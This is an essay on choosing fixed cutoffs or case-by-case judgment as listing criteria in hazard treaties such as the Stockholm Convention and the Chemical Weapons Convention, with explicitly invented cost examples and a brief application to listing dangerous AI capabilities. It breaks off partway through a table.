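# Rules versus Standards in Hazard Listing Criteria: Fixed Cutoffs, Case-by-Case Judgment and AI Capabilities

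## What makes a listing criterion a rule or a standard

Many treaties that control dangerous things use a schedule, which is an attached list of what the treaty controls, often called an annex. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 lists persistent organic pollutants, long-lived toxic chemicals such as the pesticide aldrin. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lists nerve agents and the ingredients for making them. New hazards emerge after a treaty is negotiated, so these treaties also need a way to add items and a listing criterion, the test that an item must meet to join the schedule. The test can be a fixed number or an open question that a committee answers by judging the evidence. Lawyers and economists have long studied this choice, mostly in domestic law, under the name of rules versus standards. Governments that wanted to list dangerous AI capabilities would face the same choice.

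### How an item gets onto a schedule

The Stockholm procedure is a useful example because the treaty spells out each step. *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) reproduces the text as it stood in 2019. Under Article 8, any member state may propose a chemical. The secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information and passes it to a review committee of government-designated experts, who compare the chemical with the screening criteria in Annex D of the treaty. If the chemical does not meet the criteria, the committee sets the proposal aside. A state can resubmit it and, after a second refusal, appeal to the conference of the parties, the meeting of member states that decides on changes to the schedules.

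When a chemical passes the screening, the committee writes a risk profile and decides the harder question of whether the chemical, because it travels long distances, is likely to do enough harm to people or the environment to warrant global action. If so, the committee studies possible control measures and makes a recommendation, and the conference then decides. The controls depend on the annex in which the chemical is listed. States must end production and use of Annex A chemicals, apart from specific exemptions, and may trade in them only under narrow conditions. They must restrict production and use of Annex B chemicals and cut releases of Annex C chemicals, which are pollutants that form unintentionally.

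The listing criteria are harder to change than the list itself. The conference tries to add a chemical by consensus, but if that fails it can do so by a three-fourths majority, and a state that cannot accept the addition has a year to opt out. Changing the criteria in Annex D requires consensus, so a single state can block a change to a cutoff, the number used to decide whether a criterion is met. A cutoff written into such a treaty is therefore likely to stay there.

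### When the law gets its content

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, reduced the difference between rules and standards to a matter of timing. For Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, what counts is whether lawmakers give a command its content before people act, or leave that to whoever applies it afterwards. A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before the case arises. A standard is one whose content an official or a court settles when applying it to a case. (Kaplow's purpose was to compare costs, since rules tend to cost more to write and standards more to apply.)

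*Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) illustrates the distinction with speed limits, the usual example. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule because it attaches a result to a specified fact, the driver's speed. A law that requires drivers to go at a safe speed is a standard. Drivers have to guess what a judge would consider safe for the road and weather, and nobody knows for certain until the judge decides.

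Whether a law is a rule or a standard depends on more than its wording. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, imagines a vague law on hazardous substances in a country where everybody knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. That law works almost exactly like a rule that copied the study's results into the statute. A listing criterion could work the same way. If a committee had for years read "sufficiently persistent" to mean a half-life of at least four months, a company could predict the outcome for its chemical about as well as if the treaty contained the number.

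### The same choice at two levels

Kaplow illustrates the distinction with a hazard list. A law is a rule if it lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, and a standard if it forbids releases of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. On this view, any treaty with a schedule uses a rule, and a factory manager who looks up aldrin in Annex A gets a definite answer.

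But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and there the choice comes up again. The criteria for joining it can be a number, so that the outcome for a chemical follows from its measured properties before anyone nominates it, or a judgment that the committee makes once the nomination arrives. The two levels are independent. A committee can build a list entirely by judgment and still hand producers a clear rule at the end. It is this second level, the form of the listing criterion, that the arguments over cutoffs and weight of evidence concern. (Weight of evidence means a judgment that combines all the relevant studies, each weighed for quality and relevance, with no single number deciding.)

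Kaplow's theory needs some adjustment to fit the second level. He wrote mainly about laws that people consult before acting and that courts enforce afterwards. He notes that when a decision governs future conduct, as the grant of a licence does, precision in the decision itself becomes more valuable, and it may matter less whether people could have learned the details beforehand. Listing looks like a decision of this kind, since the controls apply from then on. Advance notice still has some value, because a company choosing which chemical to develop would like to know whether the Stockholm Convention will later ban it. The criteria can also affect a product that no one has proposed for listing. Under Article 3, states that assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals must regulate with the aim of preventing those that show the characteristics of persistent organic pollutants, taking the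 Annex D criteria into consideration.

### Annex D, a mixture of numbers and judgments

Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, contains the criteria. A proposal must identify the chemical and cover four properties, and the annex gives numbers for three of them. A half-life is the time in which half of a quantity of the chemical breaks down. The bioconcentration and bioaccumulation factors compare the chemical's concentration in an organism with that in the surrounding water. Log Kow is a laboratory substitute for these factors. It measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water. The scale is logarithmic, so a value of 5 means 100,000 times more readily.

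| Property | Numerical cutoff | What else can count |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify consideration |
| Bioaccumulation | Factor above 5,000 in aquatic species or, without such data, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high accumulation in other species or high toxicity; monitoring data from living things |
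| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for a chemical that moves significantly through the air | Worrying levels measured far from the source; monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm that justifies consideration, or toxicity data indicating potential damage |

A chemical needs all four properties, but within each property the annex joins the alternatives with "or". An imaginary chemical with a half-life of 45 days in water and three months in soil and sediment would fail a pure cutoff. Under Annex D, its sponsor can still argue that it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", perhaps because it lasts far longer in cold seas. Meeting the numbers for persistence and bioaccumulation is therefore sufficient to show those properties, but not necessary. The two-day figure for air, by contrast, is a condition on just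 one alternative, the one that rests on a chemical's properties or on computer models, so a sponsor with actual measurements from the Arctic would not need it.

Even applying the half-life cutoff involves some judgment. The annex requires "evidence" that a half-life exceeds the limit, and laboratories can disagree about a half-life. Under Article 8, the committee must also apply the criteria in a "flexible and transparent way", taking all the information into account. A chemical that passes the screening only moves on to later stages, where no numeric cutoff decides the outcome. The Stockholm Convention therefore does not list chemicals by cutoff, though its cutoffs are the best-known part of its criteria.

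### A ban that needs no list

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses the general purpose criterion, which is a standard in Kaplow's terms. Article II, as published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty), treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Chlorine shows why the negotiators might have wanted a standard. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and industry uses it in many ordinary products, so a list of substances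 cannot distinguish chlorine meant as a weapon from chlorine meant for industry.

According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the treaty's three schedules identify chemicals for verification, meaning declarations and inspections, and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". In 2018, someone used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, against a former Russian spy in the English town of Salisbury. No schedule mentioned Novichoks at the time. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) point out in *Updating the CWC* that the attack still broke the treaty, because the general purpose criterion covers any chemical that people use for its toxicity to do harm. The later listing brought Novichoks under the treaty's strictest regime of declarations and inspections. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, takes the episode as a sign that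 lists are inherently limited as a way to carry out a general prohibition. That seems right, but the general prohibition has limits too, because inspectors need to know which facilities to visit and can't easily check what someone intends to do with a chemical.

The CWC's listing criteria contain no numbers. For Schedule 1, the most restricted list, member states consider whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it otherwise poses a "high risk" to the treaty's purpose, and whether it has little or no permitted use. States can disagree about whether a chemical meets these criteria. After the Salisbury poisoning, Russia proposed adding five groups of chemicals to Schedule 1, and the OPCW's Executive Council could not agree on whether the fifth group met them. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Russia dropped that group and that the conference then approved the other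 four by consensus in November 2019, along with an overlapping rival proposal from Western states.

### Timing is not the same as detail

Kaplow separates the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how finely it distinguishes one case from another. Rules can therefore be more detailed than standards, though people often assume the reverse. Tax codes, for example, are rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. A standard lets officials consider everything, but those with limited time may look at only two or three facts.

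An example from Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), makes this easier to see. A regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the risk of keeping them in the cockpit outweighs the cost of replacing them. Diver drafts the law three ways:

- No one may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
- No one may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
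- No one may fly one if they fall into any of a set of categories, laid out in tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

Diver compares the drafts on transparency (whether the words have one clear meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them easily) and congruence (whether the results match the policy). The birthday draft is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" draft sounds closest to the policy, but different examiners would interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots well, but they are cumbersome. The birthday and table drafts both fix the answer in advance and differ only in how detailed they are. The text of the "unreasonable risk" draft doesn't show how detailed the assessment will be, since one examiner might order a dozen tests and another might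 check only the pilot's age.

Detailed rules require knowledge that the rulemaker may not have. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air-safety regulator, once enforced an age-60 rule for airline pilots and refused every waiver. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted that the FAA had often promoted research into a more individual test but that none of it had produced one.

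Listing criteria divide the same way. A bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 resembles the birthday cutoff, and "evidence of adverse effects" that "justifies consideration" resembles the unreasonable risk standard. A criterion like Diver's tables might accept a shorter half-life for a more toxic chemical, with every combination worked out beforehand. Someone who complains that the 5,000 cutoff is crude could therefore want either a more elaborate formula or a committee with discretion, and each needs its own argument. Diver also doubts that adding a list of factors to a vague standard is an easy compromise, because the list makes the standard only slightly clearer if nobody states what the factors mean or how much each one weighs. The CWC's Schedule 1 guidelines are open to much the same objection.

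### Between the pure types

Few real laws are purely rules or purely standards. Bodansky describes the two as points on a continuum, along which laws also move over time. Rules gain exceptions that take judgment to apply, while standards become more rule-like as decisions accumulate and people learn what to expect. Kaplow also treats the difference as one of degree. A law that gives a partial list, or states the criteria officials will use, settles some of its content in advance and leaves the rest to be decided later.

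A presumptive rule, which falls between a fixed rule and a standard, applies unless someone shows sufficient reason to depart from it. The US Parole Board adopted something like this in 1971. Until then its members had decided when to release prisoners by considering 33 very general factors, and they gave no reasons. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, the new guidelines scored the severity of the offence and the probability of reoffending, and set a range of prison time for each combination. Officials could still go outside the range. The stronger the reason officials need to depart from a presumptive rule, the more it resembles a fixed one. It is only advice if any reason will do, and it is as fixed as the age-60 rule if no reason is ever enough.

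Under Annex D, a bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 satisfies one part of the screening, but supporters of listing the chemical must still make their case at every later stage. The Annex D numbers are not quite presumptive rules, because a presumptive rule would put any chemical above 5,000 on the list unless a state showed why it did not belong there.

For AI, the main cutoff in use is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and several laws already rely on it. Like a half-life, training compute is a measurable proxy for the hazard. It is a less direct proxy, because persistence is part of what makes a pollutant dangerous, whereas compute is an input to building a model, and two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do.

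## The cost of deciding in advance and the cost of deciding case by case

Choosing a cutoff, such as a half-life of two months in water, takes research and negotiation before anyone has nominated a chemical. Deciding case by case avoids that work at first, but companies then have to guess how a committee will judge their products, and the committee has to work through each nomination in full. Kaplow's 1992 article contains a simple economic model of this trade-off.

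### Kaplow's model

Kaplow's model follows a law through three stages. Lawmakers first write the law, which economists call promulgation. People then decide whether to pay for advice about what the law means for them, and they act. Finally, some of them face a proceeding in which an official or a court applies the law to what they did. In the model, rules usually cost more at the first stage and standards at the other two. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, calls the public costs of rules front-loaded and those of standards back-loaded. For example, lawmakers who set a speed limit have to consider rain and daylight beforehand, while those who require a "reasonable speed" leave that to whoever hears the case.

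Five quantities describe the difference:

- **k** is the extra cost of writing the rule, compared with writing a standard.
- **n** is the number of people or companies the law affects.
- **c** is the extra cost to each of them of predicting how a standard will apply, compared with looking up a rule.
- **p** is the chance that any one of them ends up in a proceeding.
- **e** is the extra cost of a proceeding under a standard.

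Suppose that everyone takes advice under either form and that no decision sets a precedent. Everyone then knows, or correctly predicts, the same law, and behaves the same way whichever form it takes. Only the legal costs differ, and the rule costs more in total only if

k > nc + npe

Lawmakers pay k once. On the other side, nc is the total that people spend on predicting the standard, and npe is the expected number of proceedings (np) times the extra cost of each (e).

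If nobody takes advice, perhaps because the stakes for each person are too small, people again behave the same way under both forms because they are all guessing. The term nc drops out and the test becomes k > npe. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner restates the model before criticising it. He notes that a legislature should not bother with the research a rule requires if it expects few accidents and its courts can assess them cheaply.

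In the remaining case, people look up a rule but would not pay to predict a standard. The rule then has a benefit that the first two comparisons leave out, because some people stop doing things they learn are forbidden and others stop avoiding things they learn are allowed. If b is the average value of these changes per person, after subtracting the cost of looking up the rule, then the rule costs more only if k > nb + npe. (This is a simplification, because better behaviour would also change the number of proceedings.) A court applying a standard might draw finer distinctions than any rule, but Kaplow points out that those distinctions improve conduct only if people can predict them.

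Real populations include both people who rarely need a given rule and people who need it often. Kaplow imagines a complicated set of rules about which roads trucks carrying hazardous substances may use. Most drivers don't learn the rules because they seldom carry anything dangerous, while companies that do so every week learn the details. He concludes that a detailed rule isn't necessarily too detailed just because many people don't know it.

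### A worked example for listing

This section applies Kaplow's model to listing criteria, which Kaplow himself did not do. Here the rule is a fixed cutoff, and the standard is an open criterion that a committee applies by judgment. The number of developers or producers affected is n, and the chance that a given developer's item goes to individual review is p.

Suppose, using invented figures, that agreeing on a cutoff costs $2.0 million more than agreeing on an open criterion. The criterion affects 40 developers, and under the open version each spends an extra $0.03 million on lawyers and scientists to predict what the committee will do. Each developer has a one-in-eight chance of an individual review, which makes an expected five reviews. Each review costs $0.2 million more when the committee has to judge all the evidence than when it only has to check a number. So k is $2.0 million, nc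 is 40 × $0.03 million = $1.2 million, and npe is 5 × $0.2 million = $1.0 million. The right side is $2.2 million, so the cutoff is cheaper by $0.2 million.

That total holds only if the cutoff stays in use for as long as its authors planned. If states have to replace it after half that time, and the savings build up evenly, it will have saved only $1.1 million, and the open criterion will be cheaper. Using cutoffs would still be cheaper overall if the replacement cost less than $0.2 million to write, since the two cutoffs together must cost less than the $2.2 million they save.

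| Change to the example | Extra cost of writing the cutoff ($ million) | Costs the cutoff saves ($ million) | Cheaper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.2 | Cutoff |
| States must replace the cutoff after half the time | 2.0 | 1.1 | Open criterion |
| No developer takes advice under either form | 2.0 | 1.0 | Open criterion |
| 8 developers instead of 40, with the same chance of review | 2.0 | 0.44 | Open criterion |
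| Each review by judgment costs an extra $0.4 million | 2.0 | 3.2 | Cutoff |

The original figures are close to the break-even point, so a small change could reverse the answer. The row with eight developers may be the closest to AI if a list covered only capabilities that appear in the largest models. If the list also affected every company that adapts or resells those models, n would be much larger.

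A treaty body might set n too low by counting only its handful of nominations. Kaplow warns against the equivalent mistake with court cases, because a clear rule can lead countless people to comply cheaply without going to court. Counting every company can make n too high, because all the producers of one chemical need the answer to the same question and could pay for it together. If the 40 developers shared a single $0.03 million opinion, nc would fall from $1.2 million to $0.03 million, and the open criterion would be cheaper.

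A treaty body would need real figures to use Kaplow's approach, and Eric Posner thinks the difficulty of getting them is a serious problem for the whole approach. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the expected harm, and the probability of an accident both when people know the law and when they do not. If it held hearings that produced all this, it would have learned enough to write the rule, so it would never choose a standard. If it held narrower hearings, it would first have to decide whether those were worth holding, which would require information of its own, and so on without end. Posner adds that legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law and do nothing resembling Kaplow's calculation.

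The second point seems right as a description, and we shouldn't assume that the Stockholm negotiators chose their cutoffs by minimising costs. The first point is weaker when applied to listing. A secretariat can know how many reviews it runs each year and what they cost without knowing what half-life is dangerous, so it can estimate part of the right side without having already written the rule. Estimating k is harder, because nobody knows how much research and argument it will take to agree on a cutoff until they have tried.

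### Frequent, similar and stable cases

Ehrlich and Richard Posner made a similar comparison in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), almost two decades before Kaplow. According to Fon and Parisi's *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Ehrlich and Posner argued that total cost should determine the legislature's choice. Ehrlich and Posner also predicted more rules where conduct is similar from case to case, and noted that detailed rules are more likely to become outdated.

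The more often a law will be applied, the stronger the case for making it a rule, because lawmakers work out the details once and save everyone who uses the rule from doing so. Kaplow gives the example of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, which many small businesses have to dispose of. Few of those businesses could work out the environmental effects themselves, and it would be wasteful for each to try, so a regulator should specify the permitted disposal methods in advance. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, most of the situations a rule would have to cover may never arise.

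The similarity of the cases matters because one cutoff has to work for all of them. Persistent organic pollutants last a long time and build up in living things, so the same few measurements are informative for most of them. AI capabilities look less alike. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would reveal little about whether it can break into computer networks, so each capability might need its own cutoff. If the 40 developers in the example fell into three groups that each needed a separate cutoff, at $2.0 million per cutoff, the states would spend $6.0 million to save $2.2 million.

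Cases can also differ over time, which Korobkin calls "chronological heterogeneity." One example is a safety device that is too expensive to require one year but, as technology improves, worth requiring the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers who leave out the device would become wrong in the second year, while a law that requires all cost-justified precautions would still be right. But someone would have to work out what is cost-justified each time.

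Fon and Parisi's model includes both how often a law is applied and how fast its subject changes. A law's net value is N × V − F − N × C, where N is the number of times officials apply it, V is its average value per use, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of each decision. More detail raises V and lowers C, but it also raises F. Lawmakers should therefore add detail until the cost of writing more equals the gain from it over all N uses. The best level of detail rises with N and falls as the subject changes faster, because change makes detail less valuable. In a booming field, N and the speed of change both rise, so the best level of detail depends on which effect is larger. AI seems to be such a field, so the fact that many companies would use an AI cutoff does not by itself justify one.

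In the same model, laws should also contain less detail when they are harder to amend. This is an argument against putting numerical cutoffs in the criteria of treaties such as the Stockholm Convention, where a single state can block a change to a cutoff.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. Fon and Parisi count the provisions in five civil codes, two of them drafts. The French code of 1804 had only five articles on torts (wrongs such as causing an accident), and they suggest that the industrial revolution had made the older, more detailed accident rules obsolete. The German code of 1900 had 30 articles on torts, and a 2004 draft for Europe had 62. Property provisions rose from 194 in the French code to 442 in the German one, which they attribute to land law becoming more stable after feudalism ended. These trends fit the theory, but the number of articles is a crude measure of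 detail, and Fon and Parisi describe the evidence as anecdotal. Since frequency and change can have opposite effects, the theory could also fit many other patterns.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Diver sorts the consequences of precision into four groups, based loosely on Ehrlich and Posner: how well people comply, how many cases the law misclassifies, what the law costs to write and what it costs to apply. He divides the cost of writing into the cost of information and the cost of getting the participants to agree. The cost of agreement matters a great deal for treaties. Two governments that disagree about how cautious to be can both accept "sufficiently persistent", but they have to confront their disagreement if the proposed cutoff is two months or six months. Diver expects bodies with many members to prefer open wording for this reason, especially if a smaller group will fill in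 the details later, as when a conference of states hands its criteria to an expert committee.

He also doubts that a simple rule is as cheap to apply as it looks, because arbitrary limits lead to requests for exceptions. Supporters of an age-60 limit for pilots would have to keep defending it, and handling the requests could take much of the effort that individual assessment would have taken. In the listing example, if all five reviews under the cutoff became exemption disputes, each costing as much as a full judgment, e would be zero and the cutoff would save only the $1.2 million that developers spend on predictions.

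Kaplow's inequality leaves out congruence, the match between results and policy, which is one of Diver's three criteria. The other two are transparency and accessibility, and wording that is transparent and accessible lowers both c and e. Diver's example is a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which would be very easy to follow and enforce but useless.

Diver suggests an experiment that could measure all three. Researchers would ask a sample of a rule's users to decide a set of hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match the rulemaker's intended ones would measure congruence, agreement among respondents would measure transparency, and average response time would measure accessibility. He considers these measures expensive and only approximate, but a treaty body could run a version of the experiment on two drafts of a listing criterion before adopting either.

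How much harm vague wording does also depends on who reads it. Diver thinks it does less harm in instructions to an agency's own staff, who have similar training and work under close supervision, than in rules for the public. The main readers of a listing criterion are the members of the review committee, which is some reason to tolerate open wording. However, those members come from different governments and have no common superior, which makes them less like agency staff. Fon and Parisi's model instead favours more detail in laws that specialised courts apply, but only because they assume that detail saves a specialised court more effort than an ordinary one.

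### What a committee might learn by waiting

Kaplow's comparison can leave out congruence because he assumes that the law would have the same content in either form. Under that assumption, a legislature that sets a number now and a court that decides later would draw the line in the same place, and only the cost of finding it would differ. The assumption can fail even if both bodies are equally careful, because the court may know more by the time it decides.

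Kaplow answers that lawmakers who lack information can commission a study at once, and will usually learn more from it than from waiting for whichever case comes up. They can also revise the rule when they learn more, as legislatures often do with tax codes, and people will have had some guidance in the meantime.

The answer is weaker when companies hold the information. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that knows how much the public would gain from a precaution but not how much it would cost each firm. The main example is the amount of capital that banks must hold. The precaution is worth taking only if a firm's costs are low, but the regulator has to set one requirement for all firms. Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement using its initial estimate. Under a standard, banks first choose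 a level of capital, expecting a requirement to follow. The regulator then infers their costs from their choices and sets the requirement.

Waiting therefore produces better information, but banks that did too little then have to make expensive adjustments, and those that did too much have wasted money. In the model, standards do relatively well when adjusting is cheap and the regulator is very uncertain about costs.

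The number of firms also matters. With many small banks, no single bank can change the regulator's conclusions. A single large bank can deliberately hold little capital, knowing that the regulator will not want to impose an expensive adjustment afterwards. In that case, the regulator might have done better to announce a rule at the start.

A listing committee could be in a similar position. If it waits to see whether producers switch to a substitute chemical, it learns something about how difficult the switch is. But a company that makes most of the world's supply has a reason to delay looking for a substitute. Similarly, if a few developers make most advanced AI models, each could delay building a safeguard that it expects a committee to require. In the table above, an open criterion is much cheaper to run with eight developers, but eight is also few enough for individual companies to influence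 the result.

### Decisions about the future

Kaplow's inequality assumes a court that judges past acts, whereas a listing governs future conduct. A producer that wrongly predicted the committee's decision loses a product, and perhaps the factory that made it, but has generally not broken the law.

This makes predictions less valuable to many producers. A company that has made the same pesticide for 20 years may wait for the decision. The companies that need a prediction are mainly those about to invest in something new. If only 10 of the 40 developers were in that position, nc would fall to $0.3 million and the right side of the inequality to $1.3 million, which would make the open criterion cheaper.

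A listing decision settles how a chemical is treated in every state that accepts it, which also makes a careful review more valuable. Kaplow argues that it is seldom worth spending much on a precise decision about a single case, but a listing decision is closer to legislation than to an ordinary trial. The inequality is therefore misleading if it counts all of e, the extra cost of each review, as waste. If the extra $0.2 million spent on each review produced a better decision worth $0.1 million, the net extra cost would be $0.1 million. The right side would then be $1.7 million, again below the cost of writing the cutoff.

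Diver makes a related argument about licences. Officials have to predict how an applicant will behave, often in a complicated setting such as a market that a new competitor wants to enter, and simple rules are likely to produce wrong predictions. He therefore expects licensing criteria to trade some transparency for congruence, except for licences that officials issue in large numbers with little at stake in each, such as driving licences. Most treaty lists involve far fewer decisions, with more at stake in each. An AI list could come closer to the driving licence case if a committee had to check every new version of every model.

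Kaplow suggests that timing matters less for decisions about the future. If so, the main choice left is between settling a whole class of cases at once and answering the same question repeatedly. Answering it repeatedly may be manageable for a treaty with few nominations.

Companies still have to invest before they know the outcome. Kaplow considers a firm that faces an even chance of a ban on its product, depending on whether the product turns out to be dangerous. If the firm expects no compensation, it will invest less. He regards this as efficient because a factory that can make only a banned product is a loss to society as well as to the firm. On this view, it is good for investors to worry about whether a chemical is hazardous. But they may also worry about how a committee will interpret "sufficiently persistent", which has nothing to do with how dangerous the chemical is. A cutoff would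 remove much of that second worry.

### How past listings harden a standard

The first inequality also depends on the assumption that no decision sets a precedent. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, sometimes only partially. Korobkin gives the example of a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If three more courts consider the same facts afresh and agree, the law remains a standard that judges happen to apply consistently. If the second court instead relies on the first court's decision, the law now contains a rule that unheated apartments are uninhabitable, while leaks and insects remain matters of judgment.

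A review committee could do the same. Suppose it accepts a chemical that falls short of the half-life cutoffs as "otherwise sufficiently persistent". If members follow that decision for later chemicals with similar data, producers can predict the result and c falls. A rejection can make later results predictable in the same way.

Precedent can make a standard cheaper or only postpone its costs. Suppose, in the example, that the five reviews come at equal intervals and the first settles the question for everyone. By then eight developers have spent $0.03 million each on predictions, or $0.24 million in total. If the first review costs the usual extra $0.2 million, the open criterion costs $0.44 million, compared with $2.0 million for the cutoff. But if settling the question takes the same $2.0 million of research as a cutoff, the states still pay for that research, and the delay has added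 the developers' $0.24 million.

Kaplow leans towards the second view. He notes that courts often announce a precedent many years after someone identified the question, with little more information than they had then. The first view also has some merit, because a cutoff has to work for every chemical that might come up, including many that nobody will ever nominate, while a precedent only has to be right about one chemical and those that resemble it.

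Case-by-case decisions make a standard more precise only if later committees can tell what earlier ones decided. For instance, a government preparing a later proposal would learn little about what counts as a "high risk" from the compromise that added Novichoks to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Russia dropped the disputed group of chemicals.

Precedents also lose value over time unless somebody renews them, and Kaplow cites earlier work that compares them to a stock of capital for this reason. A committee that has come to rely on its past listings can depart from them in its next review, but it cannot change a cutoff in the treaty. If it does depart from them, producers who planned around the old decisions have to guess again what it will list.

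## How a cutoff misclassifies hazards

Kaplow's cost comparison assumes that a cutoff and a committee would list the same chemicals. They often won't, because a cutoff applies to a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the hazard. The Stockholm Convention exists to prevent harm to people and wildlife, including those far from where companies make and use a chemical. Nobody can measure that harm in advance, so Annex D relies on half-lives and bioconcentration factors, which tend to be high for chemicals that do this kind of damage.

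A criterion is over-inclusive when it lists items that are not hazardous (false listings) and under-inclusive when it fails to list items that are (missed hazards). The same criterion can have both faults, and the numbers in Annex D seem to.

### Errors in both directions

Numeric cutoffs alone would have missed PFOS, a fluorine compound once common in stain repellents and firefighting foam. It hardly breaks down, it turns up in Arctic animals, and it affects the development of mammals at low levels. But its bioconcentration factor in fish is only about 3,000, below the cutoff of 5,000, according to *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention* (Blepp, Groß and colleagues, 2012), a study for Germany's environment agency. The fish test measures only what an animal absorbs from water, and animals take in PFOS mainly through food. Laboratories cannot determine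 a value for log Kow, the substitute measure, because PFOS behaves like a soap. The review committee accepted other evidence, as Annex D allows, and the conference listed PFOS in 2009.

PFOS was not unusual. Blepp and colleagues reviewed the ten chemicals that states had added to the original twelve and found that seven had failed to meet at least one numerical criterion. Endosulfan, an insecticide, accumulates mainly in land animals, while the cutoff is for aquatic ones. For chlordecone, another pesticide, nobody could evaluate the half-life in air, so the committee relied on computer models. Seven in ten is not a general miss rate, because governments had chosen to propose these chemicals and then agreed to list them. Chlordecone also failed because data were missing, not because a measured value was too low.

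The opposite error is harder to find among listed chemicals, because nobody goes back to prove that one was harmless. McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, offers a plausible candidate in D4, an ingredient of silicones and personal care products. On a first reading, D4 meets all four criteria. It has a half-life in sediment of 242 to 365 days and a bioconcentration factor of 12,400. In winter, its concentration in the air is similar over Svalbard, in the Arctic, and southern Sweden. It harms fish and water fleas at concentrations above 5 micrograms per litre.

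But D4 is extremely volatile and breaks down quickly in water, so very little of it reaches the sediment where it would last. McLachlan cites a simulation by Xu and Wania of 30 years of global emissions at 1,000 tonnes a year. By the end, the Arctic holds about 200,000 kilograms of PCB 180, a classic persistent pollutant, and about half a kilogram of D4. The harmful concentration is also nearly a tenth of D4's solubility in water, and McLachlan doubts that remote waters could ever reach it. Each number is accurate, but they apply to different places, because D4 travels in air, persists in sediment and accumulates in fish.

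McLachlan traces both errors to the limited experience of the experts who drafted the criteria in the 1990s. They knew mostly about semi-volatile chemicals, many of them chlorinated, that build up in top predators. The proxies work well for those chemicals but are less reliable for chemicals that behave differently, and regulators now have tens of thousands of chemicals to consider.

### Where to put the number

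Moving the cutoff for a proxy such as bioconcentration reduces one kind of error only by risking more of the other. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, uses a lower cutoff of 2,000 in one of its tests. PFOS would easily exceed that, but so would more chemicals that are harmless. Scheringer and colleagues have suggested a higher cutoff of 20,000 as part of a stricter set of thresholds for choosing uncontroversial candidates. This would exclude D4, but also more chemicals that belong on the list.

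The best position depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false listing, M the cost of a missed hazard, and p the probability that a chemical is hazardous. Listing it leads to an expected loss of (1 − p)F, since the listing is a mistake only if the chemical is harmless. Leaving it off leads to an expected loss of pM. Listing is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

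p > F/(F + M)

If the two errors cost the same, a committee should list chemicals that are more than 50% likely to be hazardous. If a missed hazard costs 20 times as much as a false listing, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A committee with those costs should list many chemicals that are probably harmless, so a long record of false listings would not show that it had made bad decisions. (For AI capabilities, people could disagree about the costs as much as about the probabilities.)

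The formula also shows where a cutoff belongs, if the probability of hazard rises with the proxy. In an invented example, 5% of chemicals with a bioconcentration factor of 2,000 are hazardous, as are 20% of those at 5,000 and 60% of those at 20,000. If missing a hazard is as bad as listing a harmless chemical, the cutoff should be somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000. If missing a hazard is 20 times as bad, the cutoff should be close to 2,000. Two regulators who agree on all the science could therefore choose different cutoffs because they weigh these errors differently.

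In a hypothetical example, states nominate 200 candidates, 20 hazardous and 180 harmless. A cutoff catches 80% of the hazardous ones and clears 85% of the harmless ones, so it misses four hazards and produces 27 false listings. A committee using judgment catches 90% and clears 95%, so it misses two hazards and makes nine false listings. A false listing counts as 1 unit of loss, and a missed hazard as 1 unit a year for ten years, or 10 units. The total loss is 4 × 10 + 27 = 67 units for the cutoff and 2 × 10 + 9 = 29 for the committee.

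The table adds two more invented positions for the same cutoff. The higher one catches 60% of the hazards and clears 95% of the harmless candidates, while the lower one catches 90% and clears 70%.

| Criterion | Missed hazards | False listings | Loss if a missed hazard costs 1 | Loss if it costs 10 | Loss if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
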